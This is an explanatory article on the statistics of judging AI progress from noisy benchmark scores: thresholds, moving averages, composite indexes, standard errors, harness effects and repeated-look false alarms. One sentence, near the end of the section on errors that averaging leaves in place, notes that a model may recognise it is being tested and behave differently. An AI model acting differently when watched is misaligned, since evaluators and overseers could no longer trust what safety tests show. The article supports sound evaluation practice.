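# Thresholds and Smoothed or Composite Indicators in Judging AI Progress

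## Two ways to read a noisy series

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks and a way to score the answers. Developers and outside evaluators run benchmarks on new artificial intelligence (AI) models, and the scores of successive models form a series, such as 52, 47 and 55 per cent. Many claims about AI progress, including claims that it has sped up or that a model has become dangerous, depend on how people read such a series.

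One way to read a noisy series is to set a cut-off in advance and check whether the latest result reaches it. This is called a threshold rule. "The model passes if it scores 60 or more" is an example, and so, essentially, are the capability thresholds at which AI companies say they will strengthen their safeguards. The other way is to combine several results into one figure, such as an average over recent models or an index built from many benchmarks, and track how it changes. Threshold rules are easy to state and act on, but a little luck can change the answer when a result is near the cut-off. Combined figures are steadier but often slower to change, and they don't by themselves determine what to do.

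### Observed scores and underlying levels

A fair coin tossed 100 times may land heads 47 times. The 47 is the observed score, the result of one measurement. The underlying level is 50, the average that the observed score would approach if someone repeated the measurement indefinitely. The standard error is the typical distance between the two due to chance alone, which here is 5. We know the underlying level of a fair coin in advance, but we never see that of a benchmark.

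Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error for a test that marks each answer right or wrong as √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the share of correct answers and n the number of questions. HumanEval, a test of programming in Python, has 164 questions, so a model that gets about half of them right has a standard error of 3.9 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, so a HumanEval score of 50 is compatible with underlying levels from roughly 42 to 58. Longer tests are more precise, but even on a benchmark of a few thousand items, a 2-point gap between two models is frequently within the noise, according to *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for comparing models.

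Repeating "the same measurement" can mean using the same questions again or drawing new ones of the same kind. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes the two in its *New Report*, which introduced a technical publication of February 2026. "Benchmark accuracy" is performance on the questions in the test, and "generalized accuracy" is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has wider error margins because they must allow for luck in which questions the test contains. Two models can therefore differ clearly in benchmark accuracy while the evidence for a difference in generalized accuracy remains weak. Anyone who reports a standard error should specify which kind of accuracy it applies to.

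The underlying level also depends on more than a model's ability. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) treats a score as an observation produced jointly by a model, a test and a protocol, plus an error term. The protocol includes the prompts, the computing budget and the person or system that judges the answers. Repeating the test averages out only the error term. If the prompts suit one model badly, even a thousand repetitions will only give a precise measure of how that model performs with those prompts.

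### False alarms, misses and delay

Suppose the cut-off is 60. If a model with an underlying level of 56 scores 62 by chance, the result is a false alarm, because the score is above the cut-off but the underlying level is below it. If a model with an underlying level of 63 scores 58, the result is a miss. When someone applies the rule repeatedly to a series, the detection delay also matters. This is the time between a real change and the moment the rule detects it. If the underlying level passes 60 in March and the rule first detects this in June, the delay is three months.

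Detecting a change sooner generally means accepting more false alarms. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the statistical methods for this problem, illustrates the trade-off with a simulated series. The numbers scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of 1 until the 500th observation, after which they scatter around 0.1. The shift is too small to see by eye. A procedure called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up the evidence for a shift from one observation to the next and raises an alarm once the total exceeds a threshold. With the threshold at 2, the alarm comes 60 observations after the change, which is two months if the observations are daily. With the threshold at 1, the procedure would react sooner, but it would also have raised a false alarm at observation 112. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) describes the field's aim as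 detecting a change as soon as possible subject to a limit on false alarms.

Looking only at the newest number is a respectable method in this literature. The Shewhart chart, one of the oldest tools of industrial quality control, works this way. Xie and colleagues report that, for a given rate of false alarms, it maximises the chance of catching a change at the moment it occurs. But it ignores all earlier numbers, which matters most when the change is small.

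### Smoothed and composite indicators

A smoothed indicator combines several measurements of the same thing over time. The simplest is the moving average. *Single Moving Average*, a page of NIST's statistics handbook, gives an example using amounts from a list of suppliers. The first three values are 9, 8 and 9, which average 8.667. One then moves along by one value and averages three again. Smoothing already helps with AI models that are still in training. *Signal and Noise* (2025) reports an experiment in predicting which of two partly trained models would score higher at the end of training. At almost any point in training, a moving average of the scores so far gave better predictions than the latest score alone.

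An average can mislead when a series has a trend. NIST's *What are Moving Average or Smoothing Techniques?* gives the example of a computer manufacturer whose yearly income rose from about 46 to about 51 million dollars over ten years. The ten-year mean, 48.7 million, is too high for the early years and too low for the late ones. NIST advises using the plain mean of past values as a forecast only when there is no trend, and AI scores nearly always have one.

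A composite indicator combines different tests into one number. The best-known example in AI is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which places models and benchmarks on a common scale. A hypothetical model that scores 40 in coding, 70 in mathematics and 82 in reading has a plain average of 64. If coding counts double, the average falls to 58, so the same test results no longer meet a cut-off of 60. The OECD, an intergovernmental economics organisation that publishes its own composite indexes, says such indexes are much easier to interpret than many separate indicators, but users often misinterpret them because they cannot see how the indexes were put together.

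### A worked case

In an invented family of models, release 0 has an underlying level of 50 on some benchmark, and each later release is 2 points better. Every measurement has a standard error of 4 points, about what a test of HumanEval's length would give. The cut-off is 60, and a level of exactly 60 passes, so the family truly reaches the cut-off at release 5.

The table shows one plausible run of observed scores. The fourth column shows the average of the latest three scores. The last column shows the value at the latest release of a straight line fitted to all the scores so far.

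| Release | Underlying level | Observed score | Average of latest three | Fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 52 | – | – |
| 1 | 52 | 47 | – | – |
| 2 | 54 | 55 | 51.3 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 56 | 62 | 54.7 | 59.7 |
| 4 | 58 | 54 | 57.0 | 57.8 |
| 5 | 60 | 57 | 57.7 | 58.3 |
| 6 | 62 | 66 | 59.0 | 62.7 |
| 7 | 64 | 63 | 62.0 | 64.1 |

A reader who judges each result on its own sees a score of 62 at release 3 and announces that the family has passed the cut-off, which is a false alarm. Release 4 scores 54, and the reader now sees a decline. Release 5 scores 57, so the reader concludes that the family is below the cut-off, just when its true level has passed it. At release 6 the reader again concludes that the family has passed, this time correctly. If the rule is to stop at the first pass, the announcement at release 3 stands, two releases too early.

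Someone reading the averages would see a smooth climb from 51.3 to 62.0. That describes the family's progress fairly, but late. The average reaches 60 only at release 7, two releases after the underlying level does, because it always includes the scores of two weaker predecessors along with the newest model's.

The trend reader ends up with the best account. After release 7, the fitted line rises by 2.0 points per release and crosses 60 at about release 5, which is almost exactly right. This is partly luck, since another run with the same standard error could easily have produced a slope of 1.4 or 2.6. The estimate was much worse at release 3, when the line was fitted to only four scores. It rose by 3.8 points per release, nearly double the true rate, and stood at 59.7. If it had been half a point higher, the trend reader would have raised the same false alarm as the reader of single results.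 In real time, the trend reader first sees the line above 60 at release 6, one release late.

### Level, rate and decision

Discussions of AI progress often treat three questions as one: what level the family has reached, how fast that level is changing, and whether anybody should act. Answering one of them does not answer the others.

In the worked case, each release is a constant 2 points better than the last. Yet the observed changes from one release to the next are −5, +8, +7, −8, +3, +9 and −3, which a commentator could read as a surge, a collapse and another surge. Miller's formula for comparing two independent scores explains these swings. It gives the standard error of a difference as the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, here √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 points. That is nearly three times the true gain, so the difference between two neighbouring scores gives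 almost no information about the rate of improvement, even though each score gives some useful information about level.

A test can also be better suited to measuring the rate of change than the level. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument for a rule that would detect whether AI systems are speeding up AI research. The rule's benchmark index needs to capture only how quickly capabilities change, not how capable the systems are overall, so it can be informative even if it leaves out important parts of real-world performance. The argument holds as long as the missing parts do not change at a very different pace from the measured ones.

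Deciding whether to act differs from estimating the level because it depends on the consequences of being wrong. Suppose 60 marks the point at which a model could help someone do damage. If the damage would be serious and the precaution is easy, a developer might sensibly take it at an observed score of 55. With the same evidence about the level, the developer might wait for two or three results above 60 if the precaution is burdensome and the damage would be slight.

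### One cut-off, several quantities

Anyone deciding whether to act needs a cut-off, even if they follow an average or a trend. CUSUM, for example, draws on the whole history of a series but still uses a threshold to trigger its alarm. So the choice between "threshold" and "indicator" is partly a choice of whether to compare a raw score, an average, an index or a slope with the cut-off. In the worked case, the raw scores first meet a cut-off of 60 at release 3, the fitted line at release 6 and the three-release average at release 7.

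Climate policy offers a real example. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments pledged to try to keep global warming below 1.5°C. In the European figures that Scientific American reported, 2024 was the first year above the line, at 1.6°C, and 2025 fell back to 1.47°C. The UN's weather agency, in WMO (2026), combined eight datasets and put 2025 at 1.44°C, with a margin of 0.13 either way, so that year could have been on either side of the line. These annual figures don't settle whether the world has passed the Paris limit, because the limit applies to long-term warming, which scientists typically assess over 20 years, as WMO's *New report suggests more global temperature records ahead* explains. According to POST, the UK Parliament's office for science and technology, a month above 1.5°C reflects weather and short-term variability, a year is an early signal, five years are growing evidence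 of sustained warming, and only a 20-year average above the line means that the Paris threshold has been reached. That average lags behind current conditions, since in a steadily warming world the average of the past 20 years describes the climate of about ten years ago.

Anthropic ran trials to measure how much its models help people with biological protocols, and set a raw cut-off at 2 times the performance of people working without the model. The result was 1.82 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times for Claude Opus 4.5. Anterola and colleagues point out that the samples are small and the results have no confidence intervals, so the apparent approach to the cut-off may be noise.

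Anterola and colleagues propose a rule for AI research that applies a cut-off to a slope instead. The rule is met if a company's models improve at least five times as fast as an earlier baseline trend over at least three months. They tried it on Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model of April 2026, using scores from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. The improvement was 2.66 times the baseline rate when measured from Claude Opus 4.5, and 3.29 times when measured from the more recent Claude Opus 4.6, which meant setting the three-month condition aside. Both ratios are well below five, but a cut-off of three would have been met only in the comparison with Opus 4.6.

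## Where the noise in AI test scores comes from

An observed score can differ from the underlying level for several reasons, and more data helps with only some of them. Random error from the choice of questions shrinks as a test gets longer. Random error from variation in a model's answers shrinks with longer tests and repeated runs. Neither longer tests nor repeated runs fix errors caused by an unsuitable harness (the software around a model during a test) or a wrong answer key.

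### Luck in the choice of questions

Much of the later work on noise in AI tests starts from Miller's 2024 article, which treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger, unseen pool. The hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, has only 43 problems. For a model that solves half of them, Miller's standard-error formula, √(p(1 − p)/n), gives √(0.5 × 0.5/43) = 0.076, or 7.6 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 65%.

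The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, n, so halving it takes four times as many questions. A test of 172 problems would reduce it to 3.8 points, and a test of 1,000 would reduce it to 1.6.

The formula gives smaller standard errors for scores near 0 or 100%, but on short tests it is unreliable for such scores. If a model solves all 43 problems, the formula gives a standard error of zero, even though a model with an underlying level of 95% would solve all 43 about one time in nine. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that the usual error bars are generally far too small on tests of fewer than a few hundred questions. They recommend other methods, including Bayesian ones, and provide software for them.

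This kind of luck affects what NIST calls generalized accuracy, but not benchmark accuracy. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives a driving-theory test with published questions as an exceptional case in which only benchmark accuracy matters.

### Luck in the answers

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Miller splits the variance of a score, which is the square of its standard error, into two parts:

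variance = (question part + run part / K) / n

K is the number of times the model answers each question. The question part reflects how much the questions differ in difficulty for that model, and the run part reflects how much its answers to the same question vary. Increasing K reduces only the run part.

In Miller's example, the model's chance of success on a question is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The question part of the variance is then 1/12 and the run part is 1/6. Together they make 1/4, which is p(1 − p) for a model that scores 50%, so the single-run formula already covers both parts. On a test of 43 such questions, repeated runs would reduce the standard error as follows.

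| Runs per problem | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.6 |
| 2 | 6.2 |
| 4 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 4.8 |
| Unlimited | 4.4 |

Four runs on 43 problems take as many attempts as one run on 172 problems. The longer test has a standard error of 3.8 points, and repeating the shorter one any number of times can't bring its error that low. Repeats still make sense where good new problems are expensive, as in research mathematics.

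Several teams have measured run-to-run noise directly. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues ran nine small reasoning models 20 times each, changing only the random seed. One of their tests, AIME'24, has 30 competition problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs. The upper figure probably describes the whole spread between runs, since 30 independent answers cannot produce a standard deviation much above 9 points. In their main results table, most AIME'24 values lie between 3 and 7 points, which is still large enough to hide many published gains.

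OpenRS's developers trained a small DeepSeek model further and reported gains of 10 to 15 points on mathematics benchmarks. When Hochlehnert and colleagues averaged ten runs on AIME'24, they found almost no improvement: the original model scored 28.7% and the first OpenRS model 28.9%, with standard deviations of 4.8 and 6.0. DeepScaleR, which other developers trained from the same starting model, averaged 37.0%, and its advantage held up across benchmarks.

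Longer tests give steadier scores, but not steady enough to support claims of small gains. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which a model must fix a reported fault in a real Python project. They ran each model with two harnesses and two temperature settings, ten times per combination, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The standard deviation of the full score ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points across combinations, with a median of 1.5. With Miller's evenly spaced difficulties, it would be 1.8 for a test of this length. The gap between the best and worst of the ten runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. If a new model beats its predecessor by 2 points on one run each, luck may therefore account for the whole gain.

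Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At zero the model should always give the same answer, but rounding and the way servers group requests still cause small differences. Bjarnason and colleagues found that scores varied at least as much at zero as at the usual settings. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the first 93 tokens (words or fragments of words) were identical. The model then searched a single file in one run and a whole directory in the other. In the first run it put its new code in the wrong place and failed, while in the second it solved the task.

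Even when a low temperature makes answers more consistent, it may not make the score more reliable. On a true-or-false test with evenly spaced difficulties, Miller shows that at temperature zero the model is certain to either pass or fail each question. The variance between runs disappears, but the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4. Wang found a similar pattern on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Most of the variance came from the answers at a temperature of 0.8 and from the questions at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same.

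Smaller studies suggest that how much scores vary between runs depends heavily on the model. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, a 2026 paper on diagnosing faults in computer systems, the coding agent Codex scored 62%, 69% and 76% in three passes with the weaker model, Luna. With the stronger model, Sol, each agent's scores differed by at most 4.5 points between passes. *When Elo Lies* (2026) entered models three times in the same eight programming contests. MiniMax-M2 earned average ratings of 1832, 1503 and 1483, while Kimi K2's stayed within 30 points.

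A composite score can also be stable even when its components vary between runs. *AgentLens* (2026) describes five runs of one coding model. The overall index had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, but 16 of the 32 test points behind it passed in some runs and failed in others. A threshold on the index would therefore have given fairly consistent results, but a rule that required success on one particular test point could easily have given different results from run to run.

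When the grader is another AI model, it adds its own noise. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), an AI judge graded the same transcripts three times, and the scores had standard deviations of 0.95 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.79 for Kimi 2.6. Complete reruns of the test gave 1.21 and 0.70. A standard deviation from three runs is a rough estimate, which may explain why Kimi's scores varied more from grading alone than from the whole process.

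### Questions that belong together

The basic formula assumes that each question is drawn independently from the pool, which is not true of many tests. A reading test may have a dozen questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage will probably get several of them wrong. The test then provides less information than the same number of independent questions would.

Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, which accounts for correlation between scores in the same group. If a model always answers the questions in a group all correctly or all incorrectly, each group counts as one question. If scores within a group are unrelated, the formula reduces to the ordinary one. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. On Anthropic's models, clustering roughly tripled its standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. For MGSM, which has 250 mathematics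 problems, each in ten languages, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. For RACE-H, another reading test, it rose by only a tenth.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect by varying the number of sources in a test of fixed length. Qiu used GSM-Symbolic, which contains school mathematics problems generated from templates, with many variants per template. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points with one problem from each of 100 templates, and 9.2 points with ten problems from each of ten templates. The usual 95% intervals, which did not account for the grouping, contained the true score only 51% of the time.

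A textbook formula from survey research explains most of this. Grouping multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions per group and ρ measures how similar results are within a group. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74 for GSM-Symbolic. With ten questions per group, the variance is 7.7 times as large, so 100 questions give about as much information as 13 independent ones.

Shared sources reduce precision much less on SWE-bench Verified. All 500 tasks come from just 12 Python projects, but ρ is only about 0.04, meaning that a model's success on one task in a project predicts little about its success on another. Qiu calculates that 40 tasks from two projects give about as much precision as 26 tasks chosen at random. Working out how much precision a test has lost requires ρ as well as the number of sources, and ρ can be estimated from earlier models' results. On SWE-bench Verified,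 results from ten earlier submissions predicted the loss for a typical later one to within 3%, as long as the tasks came from at least two projects.

### Comparing models on the same questions

When two models take different tests, one may get easier questions. If both take the same test, hard questions lower both scores, and part of the luck cancels out. A paired comparison uses this by measuring the difference between the models on each question.

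Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions and get the same result on 90 of them. Of the remaining ten, model A gets eight right and model B gets two, so A scores 53 and B scores 47. If we treat the scores as independent, the 6-point difference has a standard error of 7.1 points, so it is weak evidence that A is better. A paired calculation, which ignores the 90 questions on which the models agree, gives a standard error of 3.1 points. A's lead is then nearly twice its standard error, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

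In Miller's notation, pairing reduces the variance of the difference between two models' scores by twice their covariance. The reduction is larger the more the models get the same questions wrong, and current models tend to overlap a good deal in this way. Wang's comparisons of more than 100,000 pairs of models show that once pairing has removed most of the luck in the questions, most of the remaining noise usually comes from luck in the answers, which repeated runs can reduce.

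Pairing and repetition therefore work best together. On HumanEval, a programming test of 164 questions, Wang puts the smallest statistically significant difference between two typical models at 11 points for an unpaired comparison with one run each. Either pairing or averaging over many runs reduces it to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4 points without adding questions. The method requires each model's result on every question, so Wang asks leaderboard operators to release those results.

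Small improvements still take many questions or repeated runs to detect. In one of Miller's examples, a paired test needs about 970 independent questions to detect a 3-point difference 80% of the time, even with no luck in the answers. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that SWE-bench Verified typically needs nine runs per model to detect a 2-point difference and 36 runs to detect a 1-point difference. Their figures cover only luck in the answers, so they apply to claims about these 500 tasks, and a claim about software engineering in general needs a wider margin.

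### Three completions in ten, then six

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can attack computer networks. One of its simulated attacks, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model was the first to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of the same model had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts.

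The success rate had doubled, but the counts are very small. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for such cases, takes the total of nine completions in 20 attempts as given and calculates how often chance would divide them at least as unevenly as three and six if the two checkpoints were equally good. This would happen about 37% of the time (p ≈ 0.37), so the counts alone do not establish an improvement.

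These results don't rule out a real improvement either. The older checkpoint completed 3 of its 10 attempts, so the newer one would have needed to complete 9 of 10 to bring p below 0.05. A test with an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 30% to 60% needs more than 40 attempts per checkpoint. That is a lot of computation, because each attempt in these tests could use up to 100 million tokens.

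In AISI's tests, the newer checkpoint was also the first model to complete a second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. If the earlier checkpoint had failed all of ten attempts, this comparison alone would give a p-value of about 0.21. Neither result is convincing in isolation, but both favor the newer checkpoint, and together they are more naturally read as a real improvement than as chance.

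Ten attempts at one attack also do not show how much the result depends on which attack was chosen. Another network might have suited the earlier checkpoint better. AISI has only two of these simulations, so it leaves them out of its time-horizon estimates. METR, another evaluator, also has few very long tasks for estimating time horizons.

### Errors that averaging leaves in place

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that a model must work out without instructions. On the same day in September 2026, its maker, the ARC Prize Foundation, scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. Under the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations,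 using features that OpenAI designed.

The two headline scores also came from different reasoning-effort settings. The full results in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* let readers compare the harnesses at the same setting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

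The gap between harnesses is about 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. More runs would not close it, because each harness has its own underlying score.

OpenAI had already complained about the effect in July. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI's Bigio and Sanders explain that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. The earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with that harness. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history, the score rose to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in the higher number, but ARC Prize later found a gap in the same direction in its own tests of Astra.

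ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare developers on equal terms and the Provider Adapter to see what a model can do with its developer's own tools. Comparing a score from one with a score from the other is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% on the Provider Adapter with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which is still a large advance, but the mixed comparison adds another 37 points. Whether Astra passed an 80% cut-off would depend on the harness.

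Less visible choices have similar but smaller effects. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computer clusters and found differences of up to 8 points on AIME'24, even after averaging over seeds. When they switched between two common testing programs, one model's score stayed at 26.6% and another's fell from 22.2% to 17.7%. Scores also depend on the computing budget. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still improving at its limit of 100 million tokens, so its result of 3 completions in 10 applies to that budget.

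Averaging also fails to remove errors in the test itself. In June 2026, Epoch revised FrontierMath to address errors in 42% of its problems. OpenAI audited the programming benchmarks SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro in 2026 and found faulty tests in both. If faulty tests reject correct solutions on a tenth of the tasks, even a perfect model scores only 90% and cannot reach a cut-off of 92%. Such faults also narrow the gaps between the best models' scores, because no model can gain points on the broken tasks. Repairing the test solves this but breaks the series, since a rise in scores from the old version to the new one may come from the repairs.

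A model may also recognise that someone is testing it and behave differently, which is a particular worry in safety tests. This can happen on every run, so a narrow confidence interval does not rule it out.

### What to report with a score

A score is hard to interpret on its own. Miller recommends printing the number of questions beside it and the standard error in brackets underneath, and also giving the number of groups if the questions are related. For comparing two scores, the paired difference and its confidence interval are more useful than two separate intervals.

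A test score should come with the number of runs as well as the number of questions, because 400 attempts can mean 400 questions tried once each or 40 questions tried ten times. The number of runs should include any that the developer discarded, since the best of several attempts tends to overstate the model's ability. Readers also need to know whether the interval accounts for chance in which questions were selected, which the 1.5 points from Bjarnason and colleagues leave out.

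A full description of a score also gives the version of the test and the harness, including the reasoning effort and computing budget, which should be stated for the reasons shown by the results for Astra and Mythos Preview. In the example of 43 problems, a readable result would be "50% on version 2 of the test, 43 problems, four runs each, standard harness at high effort, 95% interval 39% to 61% allowing for the choice of problems". A reader with a cut-off of 60% can then see that the model's observed score is too low but its true score might still be above the cut-off.

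## How often a single cut-off gives the wrong verdict

A threshold rule gives the wrong verdict when a score falls, by chance, on the opposite side of the cut-off from the underlying level. How often this happens depends on how many standard errors separate the underlying level from the cut-off.

### The chance that one score passes

A score passes if its random error is at least as large as the cut-off minus the underlying level. Suppose the errors follow the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, as they roughly do on tests of a reasonable length. Then

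chance of passing = Φ((level − cut-off) / standard error)

where Φ(z) is the share of the bell curve to the left of z, with z counted in standard deviations from the middle. For a model with a level of 56, a cut-off of 60 and a standard error of 4, z is −1 and the chance is 15.9%.

If the level is exactly at the cut-off, z is zero and the chance is 50%. A longer test doesn't change this, but it reduces the number of models close enough to the cut-off for luck to matter. *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) gives the same 50% for factories that approve a production process once its measured quality reaches a fixed value.

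In the worked case, the family's true score reaches the cut-off of 60 at release 5. The last column below gives the chance that each release is the first to score 60 or more.

| Release | Underlying level | Chance of scoring 60 or more | Chance of being the first pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 52 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 54 | 6.7% | 6.5% |
| 3 | 56 | 15.9% | 14.4% |
| 4 | 58 | 30.9% | 23.5% |
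| 5 | 60 | 50.0% | 26.4% |
| 6 | 62 | 69.1% | 18.2% |
| 7 | 64 | 84.1% | 6.8% |

Someone who declares a crossing at the first score of 60 or more avoids a false alarm only if all five early releases score below 60. The chance of that is 0.994 × 0.977 × 0.933 × 0.841 × 0.691, or 0.527, which leaves a 47% chance of an early declaration. The declaration comes on time in 26% of runs and late in another 26%. The false alarm at release 3 in the run described earlier was therefore not unusual.

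Slower progress makes an early declaration more likely, because the family has more releases just below the cut-off. With a gain of 1 point per release instead of 2, ten releases come before the crossing and the chance of an early declaration rises from 47% to 79%. At the original 2-point gain, halving the test's standard error to 2 points cuts that chance from 47% to 18%.

These figures assume that each release's error is independent. When every release takes the same test, some of the luck in the choice of questions carries over between releases. In the extreme case, all releases share a single error, and the family passes early only if that error is 2 points or more. The chance of this is 31%, the same as for release 4 alone, so a real family with these levels would have a 31% to 47% chance of passing early.

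### From a score back to a level

Readers of a benchmark face the reverse problem, because they know the score and want to know the true level. JCGM (2012), a guide from an international committee on measurement, uses the same formula with the score in place of the true level. If little else is known, the chance that the true level is at or above the cut-off is Φ((score − cut-off) / standard error). In the worked case, a score of 62 gives a 69% chance, and a score of exactly 60 gives 50%, so either verdict on a score of 60 has an even chance of being wrong.

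A reader often has evidence besides the score. Suppose earlier releases had led the reader to expect release 3 to be at about 56, give or take 4 points. Bayes' theorem, which JCGM recommends for combining such expectations with a measurement, gives the expectation and the score equal weight here because they have the same uncertainty. The new estimate is 59, with only a 36% chance that the level is at least 60, so release 3 probably hasn't crossed the cut-off even though its score passed.

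### Repeated looks

If each of k independent tests has a false-alarm chance of α, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − α)^k. A model family whose true score stays at 56 has a 15.9% chance of passing at each release, so over eight releases it has a 75% chance of passing at least once.

Looks overlap when someone adds data to the same test and checks the running result each time. The overall false-alarm rate then grows more slowly than it would with independent looks, because each look reuses most of the data from the one before. *The Multiple Comparisons Problem in Clinical Trials* (2018) reproduces the figures for overlapping looks that the statistician Klim McPherson published in 1974. They are shown here beside the formula for independent looks, with a 5% chance of a false alarm at each look.

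| Number of looks | Independent looks | Looks at accumulating data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 8.3% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 14.2% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 19.3% |
| 200 | over 99.9% | 42.4% |

The middle column roughly matches the case where each release gets its own test. The right-hand column fits an evaluator who keeps giving one model more attempts at the same tasks and checks the success rate after each batch.

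*Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated* (2023) argues that the chance of a false alarm depends only on the tests that belong to a specific claim, however many others a researcher has run. In the worked case, the claim "release 3 is at 60 or above" rests on one test and has a 16% chance of a false alarm. The claim "some release up to number 4 has reached 60" rests on five tests and has a 47% chance. This distinction is sound, but the 16% figure applies only if the reader picked out release 3 before seeing its score. If release 3 is in the news because it passed, the broader claim is the relevant one.

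### Tests joined by "any" and "all"

The same arithmetic applies when one model takes several tests under an "any" rule, where the verdict is yes if the model passes at least one. Drug trials have this problem when a company measures several outcomes and can claim success if any of them improves. In an example from the US Food and Drug Administration's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), each outcome has a 2.5% chance of wrongly favouring a useless drug. The chance that at least one does so is about 7% with three independent outcomes and about 22% with ten.

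An "all" rule requires the model to pass every test, which makes misses more common. The FDA gives the example of a migraine drug that must relieve both the pain and the patient's most bothersome other symptom. If a trial has an 80% chance of detecting each effect and the two results are independent, it has only a 64% chance of detecting both. Raising each chance to 90% would raise the chance of detecting both to 81%, but this requires more patients.

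An "all" rule needs no correction for false alarms. A model that should fail is below the cut-off on at least one test and can only pass that test by luck, so the chance of a false alarm is no higher than for a single test. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) applies this principle to comparisons of two systems that must hold under several mixtures of tasks. Each mixture can keep the full permitted error rate, whereas an "any" rule would usually have to divide that rate among them. Some have suggested relaxing the standard for each outcome from 5% to 6 or 7% to make up for the extra misses. The FDA rejects this because it would weaken the evidence for each effect, and all of the effects are supposed to be essential.

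How much the two rules differ depends on whether the tests' errors are correlated. The following table covers three tests with the same standard error and cut-off as the worked case. It shows the chance of a false alarm for a model whose true score is 56 on all three tests, and the chance of a miss for a model whose true score is 64 on all three. On a single test, both chances would be 16%.

| Errors of the three tests | "Any": false alarm | "Any": miss | "All": false alarm | "All": miss |
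|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 40% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 40% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 32% | 3% | 3% | 32% |
| Identical | 16% | 16% | 16% | 16% |

Correlated errors thus reduce the false alarms of an "any" rule and the misses of an "all" rule, but they also make the "any" rule miss more and the "all" rule give more false alarms. If the errors are identical, the extra tests add nothing. Scores can be correlated even when errors are not. Strong models do well on most benchmarks because their underlying levels are high, but their errors on two separate sets of questions may still be independent. Errors become correlated if, for example, the tests share questions or a source text.

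### Why records are usually too high

A record is the highest of many noisy scores. The model that holds it probably has a high underlying level, but it probably also had good luck, because bad luck would have made a record less likely. That luck doesn't carry over to a fresh test, so the model's next score tends to be lower.

If variants have the same underlying level and their scores have independent, normal errors, the best score exceeds that level on average by 0.56 standard errors with two variants, 1.5 with ten and 2.0 with 27. Measured in standard errors, this average excess depends only on the number of variants.

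The figure of 27 comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a study of Chatbot Arena. On this leaderboard, users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and a statistical model turns the votes into scores. The team found that some developers could test many variants in private and publish only the one they preferred. Meta had 27 private variants shortly before it released Llama 4. Google had ten in the first three months of 2025, and the team found none from academic laboratories.

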